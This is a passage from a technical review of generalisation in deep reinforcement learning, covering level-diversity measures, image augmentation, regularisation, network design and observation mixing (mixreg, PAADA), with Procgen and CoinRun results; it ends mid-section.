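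*Generalization through Diversity* (Li, Varakantham and Li, 2023) instead compares levels by what the agent does in them. The method runs the current agent in two levels, records the states it visits and the actions it takes, and calculates the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of records. This is the smallest average distance the points in one set would have to move to match the other. A new level counts as different if it is far from its nearest neighbour in the existing collection. Choosing training levels by this distance alone worked better than choosing them by regret, and combining the two worked best. However, the measure depends on the agent, so two levels will look alike if the agent dies at the first gap in both, even if they differ greatly afterwards.

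Researchers can also measure how far an agent treats its levels as separate problems. *DRED* (2024) uses the mutual information between the policy and the training levels, or how much the agent's behaviour reveals about which level it is in. In Procgen, this measure was strongly correlated with the generalisation gap. *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* (2023) found that choosing levels adaptively can reduce the information about level identity inside the network, but that the number of levels limits how much this helps. Low mutual information doesn't rule out goal misgeneralisation, because an agent that runs right in every CoinRun level reveals little about which level it is in but still ignores the coin.

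Developers of environments for language models face the same problem. *SPADE* (2026) measures variety with the Vendi Score, which gives an effective number of distinct items, so ten identical copies count as one. *TRON* (2026) checks whether different seeds produce visibly different problems. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) removes duplicates but warns that the remaining environments are not necessarily distinct worlds. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) argues that most existing measures capture surface features, such as the wording of a task, and may miss differences in the abilities a model learns.

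Any measure that only compares training levels with one another will miss a factor that is the same in all of them. Researchers discovered the problem with the coin's position by moving only the coin in the test levels. Shah and colleagues proposed doing this systematically, by varying one fixed feature after another and counting how many make the agent pursue the wrong goal. This test can only cover features that someone thinks to vary.

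## Altering single observations: image augmentation

Image augmentation varies what the agent sees without adding levels. It recolours, shifts or partly covers each image during training, and the agent learns to treat the altered image like the original. The idea comes from image recognition, where a photograph of a cat still shows a cat after being cropped or brightened. In a game, augmentation should make it harder for an agent to identify a training level by its background.

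The alteration must not change what the agent ought to do. Let f(s, ν) be the altered version of picture s, where ν stands for random settings such as the position of a crop. Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, require that

π(a|s) = π(a|f(s, ν)) and V(s) = V(f(s, ν)).

The designer has to know in advance which features of the image don't matter, such as the background colour. Augmentation gives the agent this information, which a small training set may lack. It doesn't provide new layouts, enemies or physics, so an agent can still recognise each training level by the arrangement of its platforms.

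### Cutout, crop and random convolution

Cutout covers parts of the picture. The version in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* paints several rectangles of varying size and random colour over each observation. Without cutout, an IMPALA-CNN agent trained on 500 CoinRun levels solved about 80% of new levels. Adding cutout clearly improved the test score, although the paper shows the improvement only as a curve. Combining cutout with two kinds of regularisation helped only slightly more than using any one of the three alone.

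Random crop cuts a window from a random position in the picture, so the same object appears in different places. Laskin, Lee and colleagues (2020) tested this and nine other augmentations in *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data*. Their method, RAD, adds augmentations to an existing algorithm without changing anything else. Cropping both shifts the picture and hides its edges. When they tested the two effects separately on simulated robots, nearly all the benefit came from the shift. The robots were trained and tested in the same environment, so the benefit was faster learning rather than better generalisation.

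Random convolution changes colours and textures but largely preserves shapes. In *Network Randomization*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019) pass each picture through a single network layer with random weights, which they redraw throughout training. The agent sees the unaltered picture 10% of the time. At test time, it averages its action probabilities over ten random versions of each picture.

Lee and colleagues trained agents on a single CoinRun level, then tested them on the same level with only the background changed. Plain PPO succeeded 34.6% of the time, PPO with cutout 41.9%, and PPO with random convolution 76.7%. They also trained agents on 500 levels that used half of the game's visual themes and tested them on 1,000 levels that used the other half. Agents trained with random convolution and a penalty for representing altered and original pictures differently solved 58.7% of the test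 levels, compared with 39.8% for agents trained with cutout.

Augmentation can help more than adding environments if the environments differ only in appearance. In a 3D maze with a fixed layout, Lee and colleagues tested agents on unfamiliar wall and floor styles. PPO scored 55 after training on one style and 218 after training on 16. With random convolution, an agent trained on one style scored 358. The experiment doesn't show that augmentation could replace training on 16 different layouts.

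### Why it can break PPO

PPO limits each update by comparing an action's new probability with its old one. The agent chose the action after seeing the original picture, s. If the update uses the altered picture instead, the ratio becomes

r = π_new(a|f(s)) / π_old(a|s).

This ratio should be exactly 1 before the policy has changed. But suppose the policy gives "jump" a probability of 0.3 on the original picture and 0.6 on a recoloured one. The ratio is then 2 before any learning. If jumping turned out well, PPO should make it more likely, but the ratio is already above the usual limit of 1.2, so the agent learns nothing from the jump. If jumping turned out badly, the limit doesn't apply, and the update is twice as strong as it should be.

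Dividing by π_old(a|f(s)) is also wrong. The ratio would start at 1, but the agent did not draw its actions from those probabilities. Raileanu and colleagues showed that the problem matters in practice. When they removed the colour from the pictures in PPO's updates or applied random convolution to them, agents did much worse on new levels of chaser, miner and starpilot than agents trained with plain PPO.

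### Two penalties and a rule for choosing

Their solution, DrAC (data-regularised actor-critic), leaves PPO's objective alone and uses the altered pictures only in two penalties:

G_π = KL[ π(a|s) ‖ π(a|f(s, ν)) ]

G_V = ( V(s) − V(f(s, ν)) )².

G_π measures how much the action probabilities change when the picture changes, and G_V does the same for the predicted value. DrAC maximises J_PPO − α_r(G_π + G_V), with α_r = 0.1. The predictions for the original picture are fixed targets, so the penalties only push the predictions for the altered picture towards them.

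The best augmentation differs between games, and not in obvious ways. Ninja and jumper look alike, but colour jitter (random changes of colour) worked best in ninja and random convolution in jumper. UCB-DrAC therefore chooses among eight augmentations during training. Before update t, it picks the augmentation f with the highest

Q(f) + c·√(ln t / N(f)),

where Q(f) is the average return after the last ten updates that used f, and N(f) is how often it has used f so far. The second term favours augmentations it has rarely tried. In dodgeball, this rule settled on cropping early in training, but in ninja it took 15 million steps to settle on colour jitter.

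Raileanu and colleagues tested these methods on all 16 Procgen games with 200 easy levels, 25 million steps and ten runs per game. The scores are averages over the games, with PPO's score in each game set to 100:

| Method | Training levels | Unseen levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| RAD, best augmentation for each game | 109.1 | 131.3 |
| DrAC, best augmentation for each game | 119.6 | 138.1 |
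| DrAC, crop in every game | 112.8 | 132.7 |
| DrAC, augmentation picked at random each time | 99.5 | 103.4 |
| UCB-DrAC | 118.9 | 139.7 |

The choice of augmentation matters more than the penalties. Picking one at random almost eliminates the benefit, while RAD comes within 7 points of DrAC when both use the best augmentation for each game. The standard deviations are around 10 points, so that difference is uncertain. The faulty ratio probably does little harm when an alteration barely changes the policy's output, as may often happen with a small shift.

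The scores for RAD and DrAC are inflated because their "best" augmentations were chosen by scores on test levels. UCB-DrAC chooses augmentations using only returns from training levels, so its score is more trustworthy. However, this method favours augmentations that help the agent learn its training levels, and these may not help on new ones.

UCB-DrAC's average gain of 40% depends heavily on a few games, and its median gain is 18.5%. In bigfish, the score on unseen levels rises from 4.0 to 9.7, and in plunder from 5.0 to 8.9. Training scores also rise a lot in both games, so part of the gain comes from learning the games better. CoinRun's score stays at 8.5. Heist's rises from 2.4 to 4.0, which is barely above the 3.5 of a policy that cannot see the screen.

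Raileanu and colleagues also checked whether the agents had learned to ignore backgrounds. They replaced the background in training pictures and measured how much the action probabilities changed, on a scale where 0 means no change. The average was 0.25 for PPO, 0.19 for RAD and 0.16 for UCB-DrAC. Augmentation reduced the agents' dependence on backgrounds, but by less than half.

### Conflicting results on Procgen

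Laskin and colleagues also reported gains on Procgen, but only for some games and augmentations. They trained agents on 100 or 200 easy levels of three games, with three runs each, and got these average returns on unseen levels:

| Game | Training levels | PPO | Crop | Cutout-colour | Random convolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bigfish | 100 | 1.9 | 5.4 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| bigfish | 200 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 3.5 | 1.2 |
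| starpilot | 100 | 18.0 | 20.3 | 22.4 | 7.4 |
| starpilot | 200 | 20.3 | 24.3 | 24.5 | 11.0 |
| jumper | 100 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 5.8 | 5.5 |
| jumper | 200 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 5.6 | 5.2 |

In bigfish, cropping with 100 levels did better than plain PPO with 200, so cropping helped more than doubling the training set did. In jumper, none of the augmentations beat PPO at 200 levels.

In *Improving Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Mixture Regularization*, Wang, Kang and colleagues (2020) compared three augmentations (cutout-colour, random crop and random convolution) with plain PPO and with their own method, mixreg, which blends pairs of observations. All three did worse than mixreg, and in some games worse than plain PPO. Wang and colleagues suggest that altering observations one at a time adds little variety and makes the training observations less like the test ones.

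The experiments differed in several ways:

| | Laskin and colleagues | Raileanu and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | easy | easy | hard |
| Training levels | 100 and 200 | 200 | 500 |
| Training steps | 20 million | 25 million | 200 million |
| Games | 3 | 16 | 6 |
| Runs per game | 3 | 10 | 3 |

The results for random convolution hardly conflict. It scored far below PPO in bigfish and starpilot in Laskin and colleagues' own tests, and Raileanu and colleagues found the same in three games when they used it without DrAC's penalties. Wang and colleagues used the RAD code, which has no such penalties, so their poor result is unsurprising. The results also agree that some augmentations beat PPO in starpilot.

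The choice of games explains part of the remaining disagreement. Wang and colleagues' six games did not include bigfish or plunder, where augmentation helped a great deal. In Raileanu and colleagues' results, RAD's advantage over PPO averages about 14% in five of those six games, compared with 31% over all 16. (The five exclude dodgeball because its published PPO score appears to be a misprint.) Wang and colleagues also did not try rotation or colour jitter, which were the best augmentations in two of their six games, caveflyer and climber respectively.

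The crop code also differed. Wang and colleagues found that RAD's official Procgen code cut a 64 × 64 window from a 64 × 64 image, which leaves the image unchanged. They wrote their own version, so this bug can't explain their poor result for cropping, but it casts doubt on Laskin and colleagues' crop scores. An agent trained with the official code would be an ordinary PPO agent, so Laskin and colleagues' gains must come from a different version of the code or some other difference between the runs.

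However, Raileanu and colleagues also wrote their own crop code and still found large gains. They added a 12-pixel border on every side and cut a 64 × 64 window from the result, which shifts the picture but keeps objects the same size. Wang and colleagues instead enlarged the picture to 75 × 75 before cutting the window, which makes objects 17% larger and always removes about 27% of the picture. If their agents saw ordinary pictures at test time, objects would have looked smaller than in training. This could explain much of the disagreement about cropping.

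The number of training steps may also matter. Augmentation often speeds up learning, which helps most when training is short, and 200 million steps give plain PPO time to catch up. Having more levels could also reduce augmentation's advantage, since an agent trained on 500 levels has seen more backgrounds than one trained on 200. But hard levels may require a larger training set, so 500 hard levels are not necessarily closer to enough than 200 easy ones. Laskin and colleagues varied the number of levels alone, but only between 100 and 200, and cropping's lead over PPO shrank in bigfish and grew in starpilot. None of the three studies compared easy levels with hard ones.

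The PPO baselines also differ. Laskin and colleagues made the bonus for random behaviour ten times its usual size and discounted later rewards more steeply. Their best starpilot score with augmentation, 24.5, is about the same as Raileanu and colleagues' score for plain PPO, 24.7. Some of RAD's apparent gain in that game may therefore come from a weak baseline.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use augmentation widely. *Now You See That* (2026), on humanoid robots that walk using camera images, calls it a fundamental technique but argues that good generalisation also needs extra training objectives, such as DrAC's penalties. Most recent studies test agents on new colours, lighting or video backgrounds, so they provide little evidence of how many training levels augmentation can replace.

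*KAGE-Bench* (Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest recent test, using a platform game in which researchers can change one visual feature at a time without changing the physics or rewards. Filters such as a shift in hue or brightness cut plain PPO's average success rate from 83% to 11%.

Adding cutout-colour improved on plain PPO in seven of the eight hardest cases, but large gaps remained. An agent trained with cropping and resizing never learned to play well, and neither did agents using CURL, DrQ or SVEA. Cherepanov and colleagues blame alterations that move things around the screen, because the agent needs exact positions to judge its distance from a cliff or time a jump. That explanation is plausible for the cropping agent, which also used PPO. CURL, DrQ and SVEA used different learning algorithms, so their failure is harder to interpret.

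In the same game, plain PPO agents trained with one background image had a success rate about 10% lower when tested with another, but agents trained with three images showed no drop. Augmentation may be unnecessary for backgrounds when a designer can easily vary the real artwork in this way.

Augmentation works best when it resembles the change at test time. *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found random convolution better for altered colours, and random overlay, which blends in an unrelated photograph, better for video backgrounds. A good result on one kind of change is therefore only limited evidence that an augmentation will work on another.

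Papers also differ on how augmentation affects learning speed. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists faster learning among the benefits, while *DeGuV* (2025) warns that augmentation slows learning by giving the agent more kinds of image to handle. Both can be true, since the effect may depend on the type of augmentation. *Dream to Generalize* (2025) distinguishes soft augmentations, such as a small shift, from hard ones, such as random overlay. Soft augmentations leave the image easy to read, but hard ones can make the task itself more difficult.

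Newer methods try to avoid choosing an augmentation by hand. *VIGOR* (2026) describes one that produces the altered images with an image-generating model, and another that uses a network pretrained on large image collections instead of augmentation.

### When the change matters, or the layout is new

Augmentation does harm if it removes or changes information the agent needs. Mirroring a picture swaps left and right, so the best action may change from "left" to "right" while the training target stays the same. In heist, the agent has to match coloured keys to locks, so training on grey pictures could hurt its performance. The 2018 version of CoinRun shows the character's velocity as two small coloured squares, which cutout can cover and random convolution can recolour. *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) describes a possible remedy,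 TLDA, which estimates which pixels affect the agent's decisions and alters only the others. But an agent trained on few levels may already depend on the wrong pixels, and TLDA would then leave those unaltered.

Augmentation also does little when test levels differ mainly in structure. Laskin and colleagues attribute the poor results in jumper to this, since the agent has to find a carrot on an unfamiliar map. To check, they trained agents on 500 levels of a modified CoinRun, a simpler relative of jumper, and tested them on levels with new visual themes. Random convolution, colour jitter and cutout-colour helped in this test, and all three did better than cropping.

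Recolouring or cropping also cannot correct a goal that the training levels leave ambiguous. In CoinRun, for example, the coin is still next to the end wall after either change.

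## Regularisation, added randomness and network size

Unlike augmentation, regularisation doesn't require the designer to know which features of the picture are irrelevant. It makes any close fit to the training levels harder, in the hope of limiting memorisation more than the learning of general skills.

### How each method limits fitting

An L2 penalty, also called weight decay, adds (w/2)·Σθ² to the training loss, where θ is the network's weights and w sets the penalty's strength. If two policies fit the training levels equally well, the penalty favours the one with smaller weights, which tends to rely on cues shared by many levels. Suppose one cue appears in all n training levels, each level also has a private cue, and either cue is enough to choose the right action. The policy puts weight a on the shared cue and 1 − a on each private one. The sum of squares, a² + n(1 − a)², is smallest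 when a = n/(n + 1). With one level, the penalty splits the weight evenly, but with 100 levels it puts 99% on the shared cue. Real games fit this example less well, because a shared cue such as the distance to a gap is usually harder to read from the picture than a background colour.

Dropout sets a random share p of a layer's outputs to zero during training, so the network can't rely on an exact combination of them. If recognising a level depends on ten particular outputs, all ten are kept only 35% of the time when p is 0.1. Batch normalisation rescales each feature using its average and spread over the current batch of observations. Because the batch changes, the same observation produces slightly different features each time, which also makes it harder to fit the training levels exactly.

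Two other methods add randomness to the agent's behaviour. In ε-greedy training, the agent's chosen action is replaced by a random one with probability ε. When ε is 0.1, the chance of playing 100 steps without a replacement is about 0.003%, so memorising a fixed sequence of moves is useless. An agent can still memorise what to do in each position, as Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues' maze agents did. But random actions also take it to positions it would otherwise never visit, so it sees more of each level.

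An entropy bonus rewards the policy for spreading its probability over several actions. PPO adds k·H to its objective, where H = −Σ π(a|s)·ln π(a|s) and k is usually 0.01 in these experiments. A larger k makes the agent commit less strongly to any one action, much like the penalty in Tamar and colleagues' stability proof. In Procgen, some of this randomness has no effect because some actions are duplicates. Keshari found that 32% to 66% of his agents' entropy came from spreading probability over duplicate actions.

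### Tests on 500 CoinRun levels

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* compares these methods using IMPALA-CNN agents trained on 500 levels. Without any of the methods, the agents solved about 80% of new levels. L2 regularisation and dropout both clearly reduced the generalisation gap, although dropout had the smaller effect. The best settings were an L2 weight of w = 10⁻⁴ and a dropout probability of p = 0.1. Batch normalisation after every convolutional layer also raised the test score significantly.

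Random actions and a larger entropy bonus improved generalisation by similar amounts, and each helped more than L2, dropout, batch normalisation or cutout. The comparison is a little uneven because the agents with added randomness or dropout learned more slowly and trained for 512 million steps, while the L2 agents trained for 256 million. The researchers expected added randomness to help less in games that are already unpredictable.

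Combining cutout, batch normalisation and L2 worked only slightly better than the best of them alone, which suggests that all three address much the same cause of overfitting. The researchers had little success combining either kind of randomness with the other methods, and they don't know why.

Regularisation also seems to need more than one training level to work. In Lee and colleagues' single-level CoinRun test, the success rate with new backgrounds was 34.6% for plain PPO, 34.1% with L2, 31.5% with batch normalisation and 25.3% with dropout. The results varied too much over three runs to show that any method did harm, but none visibly helped. This fits the example of the shared cue, which an L2 penalty does not favour when there is only one level.

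### Selective noise injection

Dropout and batch normalisation come from supervised learning, where noise affects only how a network learns from a fixed dataset. A reinforcement learning agent also uses its network to collect its data. *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck* (Igl, Ciosek and colleagues, 2019) describes three ways noise inside the network can do harm.

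First, dropout can cause a bad move that ends the episode early, so the agent never sees the rest of the level. Second, it disturbs PPO's comparison of an action's new and old probabilities, because the two may come from different random dropout patterns. Altered pictures disturb this comparison in a similar way. Third, dropout adds noise to the value function's predictions, which the agent uses to judge its actions.

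Their solution, selective noise injection (SNI), turns the noise off while the agent plays and whenever it predicts values. To update the policy, it mixes two gradients (the directions in which to change the weights):

λ·G(noise off) + (1 − λ)·G(noise on).

The first term keeps the updates steady and the second preserves the regularising effect.

Igl and colleagues combine SNI with an information bottleneck. The network turns each observation s into a random code z, drawn from a bell curve whose mean and width depend on s, and chooses its action from z alone. The training loss includes the penalty

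β·KL[ p(z|s) ‖ N(0, 1) ],

which is zero only if the code has the same standard distribution for every observation and therefore carries no information. Anything the code reveals about the picture adds to the penalty, so a cue that helps in one level out of 500 may not be worth including. The researchers expected this to matter most early in training, when the agent has seen little beyond the starting positions and can easily mistake coincidences for rules. To turn the noise off, the agent uses the mean of the bell curve as its code.

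The combined method, IBAC-SNI, was tested on CoinRun with 500 training levels and three runs per method. The test levels were new and all of the highest difficulty. Every agent in the main comparison already used L2 regularisation and cutout. Adding IBAC-SNI clearly improved the test score, and weighting the noisy and noise-free gradients equally worked better than using only the noise-free one. Dropout lowered the score even with SNI, but by less than without it.

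Batch normalisation did worst of all. The original CoinRun tests had found the combination of L2, cutout and batch normalisation slightly better than each method alone, but Igl and colleagues compared the combination with L2 and cutout together. They suspect that batch normalisation interacts badly with L2. If batch normalisation rescales a layer's output, halving all the layer's weights makes no difference, so the L2 penalty can shrink the weights without simplifying the policy.

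The bottleneck doesn't replace the other methods. Without L2 and cutout, agents with the bottleneck learned faster but overfitted as training went on. The bottleneck also helped in a grid world with a new layout in every episode, so its benefits aren't limited to small training sets. IBAC-SNI solved 43% of two-room layouts and 21% of three-room layouts, while agents without the bottleneck solved fewer than 3% of the two-room layouts and none of the three-room ones.

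Random actions helped a lot in CoinRun, whereas noise in the network does harm. Both can end an episode early, but only noise in the network makes its own probabilities and value predictions noisy. These two problems may therefore matter more than early endings, although neither study tested this directly.

### Why larger networks don't simply memorise more

Wider networks did significantly better on unseen levels when Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on 500 hard levels of each Procgen game, with three runs per network. They used IMPALA-CNN at its standard width and with two and four times as many channels (the features each layer computes). Some games benefited much more than others, and Nature-CNN barely learned to play. A larger network might be expected to memorise its training levels and do worse on new ones, because it can represent more policies and the theoretical limit on its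 generalisation gap is therefore looser. The wider networks also learned faster when every level was new, so part of their advantage comes from learning the games better in general.

The difference between Nature-CNN and IMPALA-CNN has little to do with the number of parameters. Song and colleagues count about 600,000 in Nature-CNN and about 622,000 in IMPALA-CNN. IMPALA-CNN is deeper and has residual connections, which add a block's input to its output. In CoinRun, a version with more of these blocks and twice as many channels did even better on 500 levels, but still larger networks brought only small gains.

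Song and colleagues attribute such results to implicit regularisation, in which a network's design steers training towards simpler solutions without any explicit penalty. In their linear control problem, they replaced the policy's single matrix with a product of several. A product of matrices is still a matrix, so the larger policy can't represent anything new, yet its generalisation gap was smaller. The resulting matrix also had a smaller overall magnitude, much as if they had added a penalty on large weights.

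They then tested how much each network could memorise by showing it only the part of the observation that varies arbitrarily between levels. In one of these tests, Nature-CNN could memorise 30 levels but not 50, IMPALA-CNN could memorise two but not five, and the larger IMPALA network could not memorise even two. This supports the idea that a better network can be worse at memorising, but the images were artificial and the result doesn't carry over directly to games. In CoinRun, IMPALA-CNN evidently memorised a lot when it had only 100 training levels. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues also found that networks with more parameters memorised more mazes.

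### Where the extra parameters go

In *Impoola*, Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025) show that a network can generalise better with far fewer parameters. The idea came from a programming mistake that removed most of one large layer from IMPALA-CNN, but the agent still played well.

At twice the standard width, IMPALA-CNN's image-processing layers produce 64 feature maps, each an 8 × 8 grid showing where a feature occurs. The network feeds all 4,096 values into a layer with about 1.05 million weights, 73% of the network's 1.44 million. Impoola instead averages each map into one number, so the same layer needs fewer than 17,000 weights and the whole network has about 409,000.

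Averaging discards most information about where things are on the screen. If the whole scene shifts a few pixels, the averages barely change, so what the agent has learned about an enemy in one place also applies elsewhere. The researchers tested this in bigfish by moving all the fish together against a fixed background. IMPALA-CNN's action probabilities changed a lot, while Impoola's stayed fairly stable.

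Both networks were trained on 200 easy levels of each of the 16 Procgen games, with five runs per game. The largest Impoola network scored 17% higher on unseen levels than the largest IMPALA-CNN, with 35% fewer parameters. At twice the standard width, the two scored similarly on the training levels, so most of Impoola's lead on unseen levels came from better generalisation. On hard levels, Impoola also did better in training. IMPALA-CNN had an early advantage in coinrun and ninja, where the picture is always centred on the agent and absolute positions are more useful, but lost it in longer training on hard levels.

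*Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds the same weak point in agents that learn action values instead of a policy. Widening only the connection between the image-processing layers and the rest of the network hurt performance about as much as widening the whole network.

The same design also lets agents benefit from sharper images. Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026), in *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, varied Procgen's picture size from 48 × 48 to 112 × 112 pixels without changing how much of the level was visible. With each network at its best settings, Impoola scored 28% higher than IMPALA-CNN. The largest gains came in games with small or distant objects. More detailed observations widened the generalisation gap in Song and colleagues' linear problem, where all the extra detail was irrelevant, but a sharper picture in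 Procgen can show useful details, such as which way a fish is facing.

Horsch and colleagues' sparse masked attention limits the routes through which information can pass, rather than the size of a layer. The table gives scores after training on 200 levels. The averages cover the ten games they tested, rescaled with Cobbe and colleagues' constants, and the other columns show raw returns on unseen levels:

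| Network | Average, training levels | Average, unseen levels | Bigfish | Chaser | Leaper | Coinrun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard convolutional network | 0.59 | 0.29 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 3.7 | 8.9 |
| Attention, no mask | 0.54 | 0.38 | 11.3 | 2.7 | 8.9 | 8.4 |
| Sparse masked attention | 0.80 | 0.57 | 21.6 | 8.7 | 9.1 | 8.8 |

The sparse network's average score on unseen levels is nearly twice the convolutional network's, but three quarters of that improvement also appears in its training score. The gap between its training and unseen scores is 0.24, compared with 0.30 for the convolutional network and 0.16 for attention without a mask. The mask therefore seems to help mainly by making the games easier to learn. In leaper, nearly all the improvement over the convolutional network comes from attention rather than the mask, and in coinrun there is no improvement.

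A better network may not help when levels are very scarce. With 100 CoinRun training levels, Nature-CNN and IMPALA-CNN performed almost equally on new levels (66.8% and 66.6%). Song and colleagues also found no benefit from extra depth when they trained image-recognition networks on 100 levels. Networks of the same family with 50, 101 and 152 layers all scored the full 10 points on their training levels, but 5.5, 5.0 and 5.5 on new ones.

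## Mixing observations across levels, and training on a half or a quarter of them

Image augmentation alters one observation at a time, so each altered picture still comes from a single training level. Mixreg, which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2020, blends two observations, usually from different levels, and blends what the agent should learn from them in the same proportions. It adapts mixup, an image classification technique in which a network might see a picture that is 70% cat and 30% dog and learn to answer in those proportions.

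### How mixreg works

The agent sees only unmixed observations while it plays. Mixing happens afterwards, when PPO updates the network. By then the agent has played 256 steps in each of 256 parallel copies of the game, which gives a batch of 65,536 transitions. Each transition consists of an observation, the agent's action and what followed. For every transition i, mixreg picks a random partner j from the batch. More than 99% of the time, the partner comes from another copy of the game, and so nearly always from another level.

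Mixreg then draws a weight λ between 0 and 1 and replaces the observation with

s̃ = λ·s_i + (1 − λ)·s_j,

which averages the two pictures pixel by pixel. It averages the two advantages, and the two targets for the value function, with the same weights. Actions are button presses and have no average, so mixreg keeps the action that belongs to the observation with the larger weight.

The weight comes from a beta distribution, Beta(α, α), with α = 0.2. Most draws are close to 0 or 1. In about 42% of all draws, one picture gets at least 99% of the weight, so the blend is practically invisible. The fainter picture contributes more than 10% in about a third of draws. When Wang and colleagues tried α = 1, which makes every weight equally likely, test scores fell in some games.

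Suppose λ is 0.8. In the first observation the agent jumped, with an advantage of 2 and a value target of 6. In the second, from another level, it moved right, with an advantage of −1 and a value target of 3. A pixel with a brightness of 200 in the first observation and 50 in the second has a mixed brightness of 0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 50 = 170. The mixed advantage is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.4, the mixed value target is 5.4, and the action is "jump". PPO then trains the network to predict a value of 5.4 for the mixed observation and to make jumping more likely there, but with 70% of the weight that the first observation alone would have given.

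PPO compares each new probability with an old one, and mixreg averages the old probabilities too. If the agent had jumped with probability 0.5 and moved right with probability 0.3, the mixed old probability is 0.46. As with altered pictures, PPO's ratio of new to old probability may then differ from 1 before any learning.

Even if a policy's probabilities changed linearly from one picture to the other, the ratio would start at the wrong value, because 0.5 and 0.3 are the probabilities of two different actions. If the chance of jumping in the second picture was 0.1, such a policy would jump in the blend with probability 0.42, and the ratio would start at 0.91. These errors are small when λ is close to 0 or 1, as it usually is.

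### Why blending might help

Wang and colleagues give two reasons. The blended pictures add variety by filling in some of the space between training levels. The blended targets push the policy and the value function to change gradually from one picture to another. An agent that has memorised a separate value for each of 500 opening screens can behave in any way on a picture that falls between them, and mixreg partly constrains that behaviour.

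To check the second reason, they took a million pairs of observations and, for each pair, divided the difference in the network's internal features by the difference between the observations. The largest ratio was smaller with mixreg than with plain PPO, so a small difference between a familiar level and a new one should change the network's output less.

Wang and colleagues also ran mixreg without blending the targets, giving each blended picture the advantage and value target of the observation with the larger weight. In some games this did no better than plain PPO, so blending pictures alone is not enough to improve generalisation. They conclude that blending the targets makes the extra variety useful.

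A NeurIPS reviewer of Wang and colleagues' paper objected that this comparison is weak evidence about variety, because the unblended target is usually wrong. With λ = 0.55 in the example above, the blended picture would get the jump's full advantage of 2 instead of 0.65. The agent would have more varied pictures but less accurate targets for them, and either could explain the result. The objection seems right to me about variety, but the experiment still shows that the targets matter.

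Part of the gain from mixreg comes from the network's image-processing layers. After training agents on 500 levels, Wang and colleagues froze these layers and retrained only the policy and value outputs on the test levels for 60 million steps. Agents with frozen layers from mixreg scored much higher than those with layers from plain PPO.

### Gains on 500 levels and on other numbers

Wang and colleagues ran most of their tests on six Procgen games, with 500 hard training levels each. They drew the six at random from the 11 games left after excluding three with small generalisation gaps and two, maze and heist, where PPO did no better than random play. Mixreg beat plain PPO by a wide margin on unseen levels and helped more consistently than L2 regularisation or batch normalisation. Adding L2 to mixreg improved the starpilot score further. Mixreg also helped networks with two and four times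 the usual number of channels, as well as Rainbow, which learns the value of each action instead of a policy.

They then varied the number of training levels. Mixreg scored higher than PPO on unseen levels across the range, and it needed fewer training levels to reach any given score. This is the most direct evidence that mixing can compensate for having fewer levels. The results appear only as curves, so they don't give a reliable figure for how many extra levels would have the same effect as mixing.

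Outside tests found a smaller gain. *Prioritized Level Replay* (2020), which introduced a way of choosing the next training level, used mixreg as one of its comparisons on all 16 games. With PPO's score in each game set to 100, these were the average scores on unseen levels:

| Method | Easy, 200 levels, ten runs | Hard, 500 levels, five runs |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| mixreg | 113.8 | 110.6 |
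| UCB-DrAC | 129.8 | 126.6 |

Much of mixreg's gain on the easy setting comes from bigfish, where the score rose from 3.7 to 6.9. The average gain over the other 15 games is about 9%. UCB-DrAC, an image-augmentation method that Wang and colleagues had not tested, clearly outperformed mixreg on both settings.

*Prioritized Level Replay* also used a much smaller mixing parameter in these tests, α = 0.01, because the usual α = 0.2 did poorly on the easy setting and again on the hard setting, where the batches were half the normal size. With α = 0.01, one picture gets at least 99% of the weight in about 95% of pairs, and the fainter picture contributes more than 10% in only about 2% of pairs, so most of the training is almost ordinary PPO. Either a small amount of mixing is enough to help, or mixreg's gain at α = 0.2 depends on large batches and other details of the original set-up.

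Raileanu and Fergus list nearly the same easy-level scores for mixreg, but these probably come from the same runs rather than a second test. The standard deviations match in all 16 games, and the averages differ by at most 0.4 points.

Their table does help with another doubt, raised by a reviewer of Wang and colleagues' paper. Mixreg learned faster than PPO on its training levels, so the reviewer suspected that it might simply be a better way to train, with no special effect on generalisation. Compared with the PPO runs of Raileanu and Fergus, mixreg's scores are on average about 19% higher on unseen levels but only 2% higher on training levels, which suggests that it does generalise better. However, in five games, including starpilot and chaser, mixreg's training score is oddly lower than its score on unseen levels, so the two may not have been measured the same way.

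The same reviewer worried that Procgen might suit mixing unusually well. By the reviewer's count, half of the 16 games have a fixed camera, and seven of those eight have a still background. Averaging two pictures from such a game keeps the fixed parts sharp and blurs the moving ones, which could help the network distinguish them. This would apply mainly to parts that look the same in every level, since backgrounds often differ between levels. The reviewer asked for tests on another benchmark, and all the results above come from Procgen.

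Blending can also destroy information. In plunder, a ship's colour shows whether it is an enemy, and an even blend of a red ship and a blue one is purple. Mixreg raised the plunder score only from 5.1 to 5.7 on the easy setting, while UCB-DrAC raised it to 7.8. In maze, where the average of two layouts is not a usable maze, mixreg scored 5.4 and PPO 5.5.

### PAADA: altering pictures against the agent

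Mixreg chooses which observations to mix, and their weights, at random, regardless of what the agent has learned. Zhang and Guo (2021), in *Generalization of Reinforcement Learning with Policy-Aware Adversarial Data Augmentation*, instead look for the small change to each picture that most harms the current policy. Their method, PAADA, borrows from research on adversarial examples, which are slightly altered pictures that make a network give the wrong answer.

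For each observation s_t, with action a_t and reward r_t, PAADA searches for a picture s that makes the following as small as possible:

log π(a_t|s)·(r_t − V(s)) + γ·‖s − s_t‖².

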